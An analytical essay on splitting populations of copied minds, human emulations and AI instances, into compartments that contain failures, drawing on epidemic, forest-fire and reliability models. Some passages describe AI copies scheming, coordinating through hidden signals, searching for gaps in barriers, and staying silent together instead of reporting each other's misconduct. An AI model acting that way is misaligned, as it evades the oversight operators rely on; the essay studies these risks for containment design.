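# How to divide a population of copied minds so that one failure does not reach them all

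## Copied minds and the case for dividing them

A copied mind is a mind that runs as software, so that many copies of it can run at once. It may be a detailed computer model of one person's brain or an AI model of the kind that now answers questions and writes code. Copied minds are appealing mostly because copying is cheap, so whoever has trained one good worker can soon have a thousand. But every copy has the same flaws, and if the copies communicate, a fault that starts in one can spread to the rest. Dividing a population into groups with limited contact is an old remedy, used in the bulkheads of ships and the wards of hospitals. It is much less clear how well it works when the members are all copies of each other.

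### Emulations and instances

The economist Robin Hanson gives the most detailed picture of a society of copies in *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagines a time when it is cheap to scan a human brain and run a model with the same connections on a computer, which he calls an em. Copying an em onto blank hardware produces a second em with the same memories and mental habits, and their experiences diverge from then on. All the copies of one original human form a clan. Hanson expects most wages to go to about a thousand very productive clans, and he expects ems to trust their clan more than people today trust their families or identical twins. Much of the daily work would fall to "spurs", copies that an em makes at the start of a workday and that end or retire when it is over.

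Hanson's analysis is a forecast, and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes him as expecting it to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% if nothing is assumed. Karnofsky draws heavily on the book in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* but finds it overly specific. The useful part here is the mechanics of copying, which don't depend on whether Hanson is right about wages.

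Nobody has emulated a human brain or come close. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing the internal causes behind them. A language model trained on someone's diary would not qualify, because if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. According to the report, no method has yet recorded the individual signals of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The fruit fly is about as far as the field has got. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of roughly 140,000 neurons that steers a simulated body towards food but largely lacks learning. Copies of that fly could not diverge through learning, as Hanson's ems would. For humans, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative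 aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to collect the data over five years.

Copies of AI models, by contrast, already exist in very large numbers. Willison (2024) quotes Jason Clinton of the AI company Anthropic as saying that every server running a given version of its model Claude loads the same unchanging file. Each conversation or task is a separate running instance of that file. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that OpenAI's hardware could support about 7 million human-equivalent workers on the tasks its models could then do, with an uncertainty range of 400,000 to 300 million. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by June 2026 users at the 99th percentile were regularly getting more than 60 hours of work a day from its coding agent by running several instances in parallel. The word "clan" fits instances of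 the same model as well as it fits ems, since they all descend from one original.

What counts as one copy is less obvious for an AI model than for an em. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider several candidates, including the model itself, the hardware that runs it, and the "virtual instance", meaning the model as it takes part in one conversation. Hardware is a poor unit because successive steps of one conversation may run on servers in different states, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance is a stronger candidate, along with two views based on the persona that a model adopts. The conversation is also the practical unit for dividing a population, so separating two data centres does not separate two groups of copies. A shared fault does damage whether or not any of these candidates is a mind in the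 full sense, so that question doesn't need to be settled first.

### What copies share and how they come to differ

Ems would come to differ through experience. Hanson leaves open whether identity fades gradually or in steps as copies grow apart, though he expects newly copied teams to develop their own cultures quickly. Instances of an AI model differ because each has read a different conversation, may have its own stored notes, and works under its own instructions. Under Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, companies that build on Claude can give it a persona, restrict what it will discuss, or switch on behaviour that is off by default. These differences do not change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Further training does change the weights and makes a more lasting difference.

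So two copies can be "the same" in one respect and different in another. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* distinguishes seven such respects. The right-hand column below adds what would end each kind of sameness.

| What two copies share | When they count as the same | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Both come from one run of the first, largest stage of training | A new model trained from scratch |
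| Exact weights | Their weights are identical | Further training of one of them |
| Context | They have read some of the same text | Separate conversations |
| Activations | Both continue from the same internal computations, as when one model extends one opening text in two directions | A different opening text for each |
| Memory | Both can reach the same store of notes | Separate stores |
| Reward | Training rewards them jointly | Separate rewards |
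| Role in training | Both learned under the same kind of incentive, for example as writers of code | Training for different roles |

An operator can address the rows for context, activations and memory during routine operation by keeping copies apart. The other rows require changes to training, and pretraining is the most expensive part to vary. Much of the danger also comes from shared pretraining. The same post argues that problems such as scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims its developers never intended, are more correlated among models with a common training history, and that such models may be able to coordinate more easily through hidden signals.

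### Spreading failure and common-cause failure

Suppose a thousand copies of one AI model keep the accounts of a large company and consult a single file of notes. One copy misreads a tax rule and writes its mistake into the file. The other 999 read the note and apply it. This is a spreading failure, meaning one that passes from copy to copy through some channel. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the basic step, in which an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence) accepts another agent's erroneous output as valid input. If the company had divided the copies into twenty groups of fifty, each with its own file and no other connection between groups, the mistake would have reached only fifty copies.

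Suppose the thousand copies have no shared file or any other connection, and each receives an invoice with the same odd wording, which the model has always been prone to misread. Most or all of them will get it wrong, with any exceptions arising because a language model picks its words partly at random. This is a common-cause failure, in which the same flaw meets the same trigger many times and nothing passes between the copies. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks Claude to imagine a thousand different users sending the same message, and concludes that its decisions about how to reply are "more like policies than individual choices", so a bad policy affects all thousand conversations.

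Barriers between groups of copies can contain a failure that spreads, but they don't help when one trigger makes every copy fail. If each copy has a 1% chance of making a certain error on a given day, then in a population of a thousand, ten will make it on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that all thousand copies make it on the same day is 0.01 multiplied by itself a thousand times, which is effectively zero. If the error instead always follows from a trigger that reaches every copy on one day in a hundred, the average is still ten a day, but the chance of losing all thousand together is 1%. Dividing the copies into groups doesn't change that chance, whereas perfect barriers between *k* equal groups would cut the worst case of a spreading failure from a thousand copies to 1,000/*k*.

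Software engineers ran into common-cause failure long before there were AI models to copy. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to one specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus have since repeated the experiment with 48 versions from five AI coding agents running on 23 models, and again found substantial common failure. Copies of a single model should be even less likely than different models to fail in different places.

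In practice it can be hard to tell which kind of failure has happened. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study by McDonnell and colleagues in which three AI agents sorted cases and made joint errors 3.53 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The agents could have produced that ratio by passing mistakes along or by sharing a blind spot, and separating them would help only in the first case. The two kinds of failure also make each other worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that agents running on the same model are less able to correct an error that reaches them, because they are inclined to make it themselves. A shared flaw can therefore let a mistake that reaches a few agents spread to many.

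### The channels between copies

A channel is any route by which the state of one copy can change another. Messages are the obvious channel, but blocking only messages would leave most of the others open.

- Messages. Copies give each other instructions and report back. Under Anthropic's rules, a Claude instance that directs other instances has the standing of a user or operator towards them, while it should treat what they send back as information and not as orders. A mistake at the top of such a hierarchy therefore carries more authority than one at the bottom. Ems might have a stranger version of this channel: Hanson suggests that two of them could read the surface of each other's minds by bringing matching brain areas into matching states.
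- Shared files and memory. One copy writes and another reads, perhaps long after the writer has ended. If a model's weights stay fixed while it works, a shared store of notes becomes the main place, or the only one, where its knowledge and plans can develop. Bad plans can persist there too.
- Training data. Developers may train the next version of a model on records of what the present copies did. One copy's bad habit can then reach every successor.
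- Common updates. A new model file replaces the old one on every server. Such an update may carry something that one copy learned, or a fresh mistake by an engineer. In both cases the flaw arrives through a channel, so a staggered release has a chance of catching it. No release schedule can catch a flaw that the copies had from the beginning.
- Shared tools and staff. Copies that never exchange a word may still use one search index or answer to one human supervisor. A copy that corrupts the index or misleads the supervisor affects everyone else who relies on them.
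- New copies made from an affected one. Hanson expects employers to train one em and then copy it many times. Karnofsky imagines digital people who copy themselves hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem, keep the most successful copy and multiply that. If the winner has a hidden flaw, the whole next generation has it, and barriers between the existing copies are beside the point. Backups offer a way out, and Hanson thinks ems could afford one at least every five minutes of their own time, but someone has to know when the trouble began.

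### Compartments and the three design questions

A compartment is a group of copies that communicate freely with each other and only in limited ways with the rest. A clan's partition is its division into compartments. A firebreak is a rule or barrier that blocks, narrows or delays a channel between compartments. Keeping separate stores of notes blocks a channel, and holding an update in one compartment for a week before the others receive it delays one. In Hanson's example of narrowing, two ems each put a copy of themselves into a sealed "safe", where the copies discuss a secret. A single bit comes out, which is enough to tell one em that it would agree with the other if it knew the facts.

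Anyone dividing a population of copied minds has to decide how large the compartments should be. Small compartments limit the damage from a single failure, but they create more boundaries to guard and leave each mind with fewer colleagues to learn from.

The next decision is which channels to restrict, and the groups that form by themselves may be a poor guide. Dividing Hanson's ems by team, for example, would leave their clans connected. The ems mostly work in teams, which employers copy whole and whose members socialise mainly with each other, but each member also belongs to a clan that has copies in thousands of other teams and shares advice and money.

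Dividing a population of copies also slows its learning and weakens its coordination. Epoch AI points out that millions of AI workers who pooled what they learned on the job could accumulate knowledge much faster than people do, and a compartment that doesn't share its lessons gives up part of that gain. Neighbouring groups may welcome the weaker coordination, though. *Cooperate or Specialize*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, predicts that societies of emulations will be wary of clans whose members cooperate too strongly with each other.

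No society of emulations exists to observe, and nobody has run a large population of AI copies under different partitions to see which does best, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Mathematical models of epidemics and networks give exact answers about hypothetical populations. Experiments on AI agents use real copies, but in small numbers and for short periods. Experiments on human groups show how separation affects learning, though among people who are not copies of one another. Ships, computing services and hospitals have long records of barriers that held or failed. But a ship's bulkheads only have to hold back water, whereas members of secret organisations sometimes look for ways around the barriers between them. Copies of AI models that their developers had meant to isolate did the same in several incidents in 2026.

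## Models of how large a compartment should be and how much it may leak

A simple model can find the compartment size that best balances limiting damage against sharing lessons. The worked example below shows which quantities affect that size, and by how much. Its numbers are invented, because nobody has measured them for a population of copied minds.

### A cost model with perfect barriers

Suppose an operator divides a clan into compartments of *m* copies, and nothing crosses between them. Failures start independently, at an average rate of *r* per copy per year, and each one spreads to the whole compartment. Each copy that fails loses work equal to *c* years of one copy's output. Sharing what they learn is worth *b* ln *m* to each copy per year, where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives diminishing returns, because each doubling of the compartment adds the same amount per copy, about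 0.69*b*, whether it goes from 10 copies to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. Experiments on separated groups give some idea of what sharing is worth, but the logarithmic curve is an assumption.

A copy fails whenever any of the *m* members of its compartment starts a failure, which happens *rm* times a year. Its yearly gain from belonging to the compartment is therefore

*b* ln *m* − *rcm*

Adding one member to a compartment of *m* members raises the value of sharing by about *b*/*m* and the expected loss by *rc*. The best size is *m* = *b*/(*rc*), where the two increases are equal.

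Let *b* be 0.05, so that each doubling of the compartment adds about 3.5% to a copy's output. Let *r* be 0.00001, so that each copy starts a failure once in 100,000 years on average, and let *c* be 0.5, so that each affected copy loses half a year's work in a failure. The best size is then 0.05/(0.00001 × 0.5), or 10,000 copies. A compartment of that size fails about once in ten years. Each copy gains 46% from sharing and loses 5% to failures, a net gain of 41% over working alone.

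The formula for compartment size does not include the size of the clan, because the benefits of sharing and the damage from a failure both stop at the compartment's barrier. A clan of a million copies should have 100 compartments of 10,000 copies each, and a clan of a billion should have 100,000 compartments of the same size.

Small errors in compartment size reduce output only slightly. Each copy produces about 1% less at 5,000 copies per compartment than at the best size of 10,000, and about 1.5% less at 20,000. Compartments ten times too large reduce output by 33%, compared with 7% for compartments ten times too small. An operator who is unsure of the failure rate *r* should therefore favour small compartments. If *r* is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower than 0.00001, its average is about 0.00005, and the best size drops to about 2,000.

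### What leaks do to the best size

Real barriers leak, and the leak rate, *e*, is the average number of other compartments to which one affected copy passes a failure. If a failed compartment contains *m* affected copies, it causes an average of *em* other compartments to fail. This is the compartment reproduction number. If it is 0.5, one failed compartment causes an average of 0.5 further failures, which cause 0.25 more, and so on, for a total of two including the first. In general the total is 1/(1 − *em*). Once *em* reaches 1, the sum has no limit and an outbreak may spread through the whole clan, so *m* has to stay below 1/*e*.

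With the extra compartments included, the yearly gain per copy becomes

*b* ln *m* − *rcm*/(1 − *em*)

This is greatest when (1 − *em*)² = *rcm*/*b*. Suppose *e* = 0.001, meaning that one affected copy in a thousand passes the failure to another compartment. Compartments must then stay below 1,000 copies, and the best size falls from 10,000 to about 730. At that size the compartment reproduction number is 0.73, and an average outbreak affects 3.7 compartments, or about 2,700 copies. The same calculation for other leak rates, still with invented values of *b*, *r* and *c*, gives the following results.

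| Leak rate *e* | Upper limit on size, 1/*e* | Best size | Compartments per outbreak | Copies per outbreak | Net gain per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 41% |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 8,390 | 1.1 | 9,160 | 41% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 3,820 | 1.6 | 6,180 | 38% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 730 | 3.7 | 2,700 | 32% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 90 | 10.5 | 950 | 22% |

Leaks do harm mainly by forcing compartments to shrink. At a leak rate of 0.001, each copy loses only 1.4% of its output a year to failures, compared with 5% with perfect barriers, but the value of sharing falls from 46% to 33%. Cutting the leak rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 would be worth about 6.5% of output, which is the most an operator should spend on the better barrier.

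Outbreak sizes vary widely around these averages. If leaks happen independently, 48% of outbreaks at the 730-copy size never leave the compartment where they started, while a few reach two dozen compartments or more. If the operator had instead chosen compartments of 1,100 copies with the same leak rate, the compartment reproduction number would be 1.1. By the standard equation for the final size of an epidemic, each failure would then have an 18% chance of becoming a large outbreak, and a large outbreak would reach about 18% of the clan. In a clan of a million copies, the average would be about 31,000 copies per failure, more than ten times as many as at 730. Once compartments are too large for their leak rate, the average damage from a failure therefore depends on the size of the clan.

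The limit of 1/*e* depends on every copy having its own opportunities to leak. If all traffic out of a compartment passes through one gateway, the number of other compartments that a failure reaches may depend on the gateway and hardly at all on how many copies are behind it. Suppose that number is 0.5 for a compartment of any size. The best size is then half the best size with perfect barriers, or 5,000 copies, and larger compartments do not make outbreaks grow without limit. Removing each copy's own routes out can therefore help more than making compartments smaller.

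### Spread inside the compartment

The cost model assumes that a failure always spreads to the whole compartment. Ball, Mollison and Scalia-Tomba (1997), in *Epidemics with Two Levels of Mixing*, treat the more general case of a disease that spreads easily within a household or school and occasionally to anyone in the population. They multiply the average size of an outbreak confined to one group by the average number of infectious contacts one infected person makes in the population at large. A large epidemic is possible only if the result exceeds 1. The compartment reproduction number *em* is the special case in which an outbreak within a group always infects all *m* members.

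In their numerical example, groups have 1,000 members, and each infected member infects any given other member with probability 0.003 and makes one infectious contact in the wider population. An outbreak inside a group then averages about 900 cases, so the group-to-group reproduction number is also about 900. Vaccinating 80% of the population by covering everyone in four groups out of five only reduces this number to 180. Vaccinating 80% of the members of every group reduces it to 0.5, because an outbreak inside a group then dies out after 2.5 cases on average. But if coverage is only 50% in 1% of the groups, a large epidemic is possible again.

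For copied minds, the equivalent of a vaccine might be a check that stops one copy from accepting an incorrect note from another. The example suggests installing these checks evenly across compartments before perfecting them in any one compartment.

It also suggests another reason to keep compartments small, provided every member can reach every other. In an unvaccinated group of 200 with the same probability of 0.003, each infected member infects about 0.6 others, and an outbreak averages about 2.5 cases instead of 900. Shrinking a compartment brings no such benefit if each copy deals with the same few colleagues regardless of the compartment's size. Copies that pass work along a chain can have sizeable local outbreaks even with only two neighbours each. Ball and colleagues' formula for a ring puts the average local outbreak at 19 members when a failure crosses each link with probability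 0.9, and at three when the probability is 0.5.

Unequal compartments are more dangerous than their average size suggests, because a leak that lands on a random copy is more likely to land in a large compartment. Suppose that 90% of compartments have 100 copies and 10% have 9,100. The average compartment size is 1,000, but a leak that lands on a random copy reaches a compartment of 8,290 copies on average. At a leak rate of 0.0005, an operator who used the average compartment size would calculate a safe reproduction number of 0.5, when the correct figure is about 4.1.

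### Harm that grows faster than the number lost

The cost model assumes the same cost for each failed copy whether ten fail together or ten thousand. In practice, the rest of the clan can probably cover for ten missing copies but may not have the spare capacity to cover for ten thousand. One way to model this is to set the cost per failed copy to *c*(1 + *m*/*h*), where *h* is the number of simultaneous losses at which the cost per copy doubles. With perfect barriers, the best size then satisfies *m* + 2*m*²/*h* = *b*/(*rc*). In the worked example, the best size falls from 10,000 to 5,000 if *h* is 10,000, and to 2,000 if *h* is 1,000.

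This can also make the best compartment size depend on the size of the clan again. If the harm comes from losing a large share of the clan, *h* grows with the clan, and a large clan can have larger compartments. But *h* and the best size stay fixed if the harm depends on the absolute number of errors that reach customers in one day.

### Firebreaks for expected and unexpected fires

So far every copy has had the same chance of starting a failure. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 1999) deals with uneven risks, using a model of forest fires in which trees stand on a 32 by 32 grid. One spark lands, and the fire burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards. If trees are placed at random, planting more of them raises the yield only up to the density at which most of them join into one connected mass. Beyond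 that density, a single spark can burn most of the forest.

A designer who knows where sparks tend to land can plant much more densely. Carlson and Doyle added trees one at a time, each where it raised the expected yield most, and reached yields above 0.9. The resulting forest has compact patches separated by lines of empty sites, and the patches are small where sparks are likely and large where sparks are rare. An operator could likewise put copies that read unvetted material from the internet in small compartments and copies that do routine work on trusted files in large ones.

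How much smaller the risky compartments should be depends on what barriers cost. In the cost model, compartments with ten times the failure rate should be a tenth of the size. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved the forest model exactly and found that size should fall more slowly as the failure rate rises. Patches with eight times as many sparks should be a quarter of the size, because the cost of a firebreak depends on its length. As the number of dimensions grows, their rule approaches that of the cost model. The cost model's rule seems right for copies, because they have no geography and any copy can be a neighbour of any other.

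The optimal forest does well against the fires its designer expected and badly against others. A single tree in a firebreak lets the fire into the next patch. If the forest was designed for sparks concentrated in one area and they begin to land evenly, a patch's chance of burning becomes proportional to its size. Large fires then become more common, because the designer put the largest patches where there seemed to be least danger. The large compartment for routine work carries the same risk. If harmful instructions turn up in the trusted files, where the operator expected no trouble, they will reach the most copies.

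Carlson and Doyle mention that engineers commonly accept somewhat less than the highest yield in return for a margin of safety. Newman and colleagues quantified the loss in yield. They point out that maximising the average yield leaves room for rare, disastrous fires even when nothing unexpected happens, so they gave large losses more than proportional weight. This shrank the largest patches, and on a grid of 128 by 128 sites the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with a stronger aversion to large losses. They conjectured that the smaller patches would also help against gaps in the firebreaks and changes in spark patterns.

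Dividing a population finely would probably lose more with copies than with trees. As *Highly optimized tolerance and power laws in dense and sparse resource regimes* explains, firebreaks on a very large grid take up almost none of the land, so a forester can divide the forest finely and lose very little. The main loss from dividing copies is what they no longer learn from each other, even if an operator can set up a separate store of notes in minutes. In the worked example, going from compartments of 10,000 to compartments of 2,000 gives up sharing worth 8% of output.

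### Channels that carry both rescue and infection

Choosing which channels to restrict is harder when the same channel does both good and harm. Conservation biologists have argued about an example since 1996, when Hess modelled animals that live in separate patches of habitat. Animals that move between patches can resettle one whose population has died out, but they can also bring disease, which makes populations die out faster. In Hess's model, more movement at first increases the number of occupied patches, but over some range it reduces that number.

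*Infectious disease in animal metapopulations* (Park, 2012) rebuilt and extended this model. When healthy populations die out at a rate of 1, infected ones die out at a rate of 2, and infected arrivals have an even chance of starting an outbreak, patches stay occupied only if the movement rate exceeds 1. If germs do not survive long outside an animal, occupancy rises with movement until the rate reaches about 3, when the disease takes hold and occupancy drops sharply.

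Two replies to Hess appeared in 2002. Gog and colleagues let animals also catch the disease from an outside source, such as another species, and found that more movement was unlikely to do harm unless such infections were rare. McCallum and Dobson, in *Disease, habitat fragmentation and conservation*, added a second host species and let patches recover and become resistant. They concluded that the benefits of connecting habitats far outweigh the risk of spreading disease. The disagreement depends on where infection comes from. If it arrives from outside anyway, closing the corridors prevents little of it and still stops animals from resettling empty patches.

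Park added germs that stay behind in a patch after its animals have gone, much as errors persist in a shared store of notes. If the contamination lasts long and infects newcomers easily, occupancy keeps rising as movement increases. But occupancy is a poor measure of success for a clan, because infected patches count as occupied and, at high movement rates, make up most of the occupied patches in Park's model. A clan with open channels could likewise have all its compartments running, but most of them with the same fault.

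Copied minds can also avoid Hess's dilemma in a way that animals cannot. An animal that resettles a patch may bring germs with it, but an operator can restart a failed compartment from a clean saved file without connecting it to any running copy. The restarted copies will lack whatever the old ones learned after the file was saved. To keep that knowledge, the operator also needs a channel for records. This could run one way into an archive that other compartments cannot read until someone has checked the records.

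### An experiment with springtails

In the 1970s, ecologists began to suggest that networks made of well-connected clusters, with few links between them, would contain damage better than other networks. According to *The Importance of Being Modular* (Sales-Pardo, 2017), experimental evidence was lacking until 2017. *Effects of Network Modularity on the Spread of Perturbation Impact* (Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues, 2017) then reported some, from an experiment on springtails, tiny arthropods that live in soil. The team's earlier conference abstract, *Networks on the workbench* (2014), describes the set-up. Hundreds of springtails moved freely between patches in a network. The researchers removed most of the animals from one patch and tracked the numbers in the others with image-recognition software.

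In strongly clustered networks, the effect of depleting a patch stayed within that patch's cluster. Patches in that cluster had fewer animals than patches at the same distance in other clusters, so the clustering itself protected the patches outside it. In the team's simulations, clustered networks held fewer animals than others when there was no disturbance. The protection made up for this drawback even when a local disturbance was small. The drawback is less certain than the protection, because when the team compared networks of the same size in 2014, they saw no trend in the number of animals as clustering increased.

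The springtail experiment is better evidence about lost capacity than about spreading faults, because neighbours fill the gap left by removed springtails, whereas a bad note multiplies as copies pass it on. A field study of seaweed is more relevant to spreading faults because the damage came from an invader. Mintrone, Rindi and colleagues (2025), in *Modularity buffers the spread of spatial perturbations in macroalgal networks*, found that algal turfs invaded mainly the untouched patches in the cluster that the researchers had disturbed. Neither experiment tests compartments whose members are all prone to the same fault.

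### Facts and habits need bridges of different widths

A firebreak can also narrow a channel without closing it, and what gets through then depends partly on what is spreading. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) distinguish simple contagions, which need contact with only one source, from complex ones, which need contact with at least two different sources. Repeated contact with the same source is not enough for a complex contagion. Colds and football scores are simple contagions, while joining a strike or adopting an unproven technology is often complex. People may wait until enough others have joined to make it worthwhile, until they have seen it work for someone they know, or until they are sure that others will approve. They may also get carried along by the mood of a crowd.

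When people are arranged on a ring, each with ties to their nearest neighbours, and a person takes up a habit after contact with *a* others who have it, the habit needs a bridge of *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties to spread from one group to another. A fact that can be learned from one source needs one tie, a habit that takes two sources needs three, and a habit that takes three sources needs six. In the two-source case, one person on the far side takes up the habit through two of the ties. That person is then one source for a neighbour, and the third tie provides the other.

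Centola and Macy then simulated a grid of 40,000 people with eight neighbours each, and replaced some of the local ties with ties to random people. A small number of random ties made a simple contagion spread much faster. A habit that needed two sources spread no faster with a small number of random ties, but did spread faster with a moderate number. When too many ties were random, the habit stopped spreading because the local clusters that had reinforced it were gone.

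A few narrow links between compartments would let facts through, including false ones, but hold back habits, good or bad, that take several sources to catch on. An operator might want this for warnings about a newly discovered fault, which every compartment should hear without adopting the others' working methods. Distance adds no protection, because wide bridges, meaning many links between the same two groups, can span long distances, as *Complex contagions* (2022) observes of social media. Any two compartments that use the same busy message board have a wide bridge between them.

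It is debatable how well a narrow bridge holds back habits. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that long ties speed up the spread of habits when adoption is somewhat noisy, as it would be among copies of a language model. If each contact with a single source has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing on a habit, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 such contacts will do so. The first copy to take up the habit becomes a local source for the other copies in its compartment. On those numbers, a narrow bridge delays a habit but can't be relied on to stop it.

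Copies also may not wait for several sources, since one instruction from an instance that directs them may be enough to change how they work. Even a copy that waits for three reports may get them from three copies of one model that share a blind spot, or from one faulty copy and two more that it started. A rule that requires several sources should therefore require them to be in different compartments, and it works best if the compartments don't all run the same model.

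### Where the assumptions fail for copies

People in the model of Ball and colleagues can catch the disease only once, but a copy restarted from the same file has the same weakness as before. A compartment that an operator has just cleaned can therefore catch the failure again from a neighbour it had infected. The operator has to restart all the affected compartments together or correct the weakness first. A correction can reach every copy within hours, which no vaccine could do for people, but it travels through the common update channel, where a faulty correction would spread just as fast.

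These formulas give only the final number of members an outbreak reaches, so delaying a channel does not change their results. Delay helps only if someone notices the failure in the meantime. Suppose operators take three days on average to notice a failure, with the same chance of noticing on each day, and hold all traffic between compartments for a week. About 10% of failures would still be unnoticed after the week, so the delay would cut the leak rate roughly tenfold. Starting from a leak rate of 0.001, that raises the best compartment size from 730 copies to nearly 3,900, not counting what the copies lose by getting each other's lessons a week late.

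A constant leak rate is harder to defend. Experiments have measured how readily errors pass between AI agents, but in groups far smaller than a compartment of 730. Any such rate also describes only accidental leaks. Unlike a germ or a fire, a copy that wants to reach other compartments might look for gaps in the barrier. Because the copies think alike, if one finds a gap, many others probably will too. The leak rate would then jump in all compartments at about the same time, and a partition designed to stay just below the threshold would exceed it everywhere.

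The cost model's most plainly false assumption is that failures are independent, each starting in a single copy. Changing *m* does not affect common-cause failures, so an operator should leave them out of *r* when choosing a size. If they make up half the failures in the worked example, *r* falls to 0.000005 and the best size with perfect barriers doubles to 20,000. A clan whose failures mostly have a common cause therefore has less reason to divide into small compartments, although it may be in more danger than a clan whose failures spread.

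## What barriers cannot stop when the members are copies

Dividing strangers into groups limits what passes between the groups. It also puts different people in each group, and they tend to make different mistakes and decisions. Dividing copies only limits what passes between them. Copies on opposite sides of a perfect barrier still fail on the same inputs, and they may reach the same decision without communicating. Copies can also pick up each other's traits from data that looks meaningless to a human reader.

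### Common causes set a floor

Suppose an operator runs three compartments in parallel, so that work continues as long as one of them functions, and each has a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures were independent, all three would fail on the same day with a probability of 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. Reliability engineers don't trust this multiplication. The simplest correction in the handbook that the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, provides for its risk analysts is the beta-factor model. It splits each component's failure probability *Q* into an independent part, (1 − β)*Q*, and a common-cause part, β*Q*, and it assumes that a common cause always takes out the whole group. With *n* compartments, the probability that all of them fail together is about

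((1 − β)*Q*)ⁿ + β*Q*

Adding compartments shrinks only the first term. If a tenth of failures have a common cause, β is 0.1 and the second term stays at 0.0001 however many compartments there are.

| Compartments | All fail, β = 0 | All fail, β = 0.01 | All fail, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.000011 | 0.000101 |
| 3 | 0.000000001 | 0.000010 | 0.000100 |
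| 10 | effectively 0 | 0.000010 | 0.000100 |

With β at 0.1, a second compartment cuts the risk of total loss by a factor of ten, a third cuts the remaining risk by less than 1%, and more make no noticeable difference. Total loss is about nine times less likely with two compartments and a β of 0.01 than with a hundred compartments and a β of 0.1.

Nobody has measured β for copied minds, but it is probably higher than for pumps. Two pumps of the same design wear at different rates and have different repair histories, whereas a model's weights don't wear. At a β of 0.5, even ten compartments would all fail together about once in 2,000 days.

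The model is crude because it allows only for the loss of one component or all of them. According to the NRC's handbook, plant operators have mostly replaced it with finer models, though it remains useful where data are scarce. The NRC's own models use "alpha factors", which are the shares of past failure events that disabled exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. If each compartment still shares a tenth of its failures with others, but only 3% of its failures reach all three compartments, the chance of total loss falls from 0.0001 to 0.00003.

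### Making compartments different

An operator can lower the floor only by making the compartments differ in something that matters to the failure. The NRC lists design, maintenance, operating practice and environment among the factors that can make components fail together. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, its analysts found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. The figure is uncertain because the database records events one unit at a time and analysts must infer links between units. Still, it suggests that similar equipment shares fewer failures when it operates in different surroundings.

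Different designs can share a part, too. In 1998 the Sequoyah nuclear plant had failures in both its motor-driven and its turbine-driven feedwater pumps. The fault was in the packing, the seal around the shaft, which both kinds of pump had, so using two kinds of drive didn't help. Similarly, a fault in a search index could affect two compartments that run different models but both consult that index.

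Copied minds can be made to differ in their training, tools and exposure. Training a separate model is the most thorough change and the most expensive, and even then the models may not fail independently, as the programs that Knight and Leveson tested did not. Separate tools cost less. Varying exposure often costs the least, and it helps because a trigger can strike every compartment on the same day only if it reaches them all that day. An operator who introduces a new type of document in one compartment a week before the others has a week to notice the flaw, although this doesn't remove it.

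Variation has drawbacks even when training is free. A clan with two models has two sets of flaws, so there will more often be a failure in at least one compartment, and the second model may be worse than the first. Variation can still be worthwhile. Suppose that one of the three compartments switches to a model that fails twice as often, with a probability of 0.002 a day, and that the chance of a cause that makes both models fail is only 0.00001. Total loss is then about a tenth as likely as with three copies of the better model.

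### Choosing alike without messages

Shared reasoning can also produce a coordinated decision. In *Metamagical Themas*, the AI researcher Hofstadter (1985) describes a game he set up by letter for twenty friends. Each friend had to answer "cooperate" or "defect" without consulting anyone, and Hofstadter matched that answer with each of the other nineteen in a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator got $5 and left the cooperator with nothing. Each friend would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. But each friend earns more by defecting, whatever the others do. With eleven cooperators and nine defectors, for instance, the cooperators would get $30 each and the defectors $63 each.

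Of the first seven friends whose answers Hofstadter recounts, five defected. One of them, Sidney Nagel, had lost sleep looking for a way to justify cooperating. He concluded that his choice would not affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat theirs as fixed.

Hofstadter thought this missed a step. Two pupils in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 both get 39, though neither influences the other. Similarly, if reasoning alone settles what to do in the game, all rational players will reach the same answer, so either everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Each player does better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. He called people who reason this way superrational.

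His friends were evidently not alike enough for this to work. Copies are much more alike, and philosophers discuss the extreme case, in which a player faces an exact duplicate, as the twin prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police question two suspects in separate cells so that they can't agree on what to say. Separating twins may achieve very little, because they can make the same choice without communicating. An operator who offers each isolated compartment a reward for reporting misconduct in the others has set up much the same game, and the copies may all stay silent without having agreed to.

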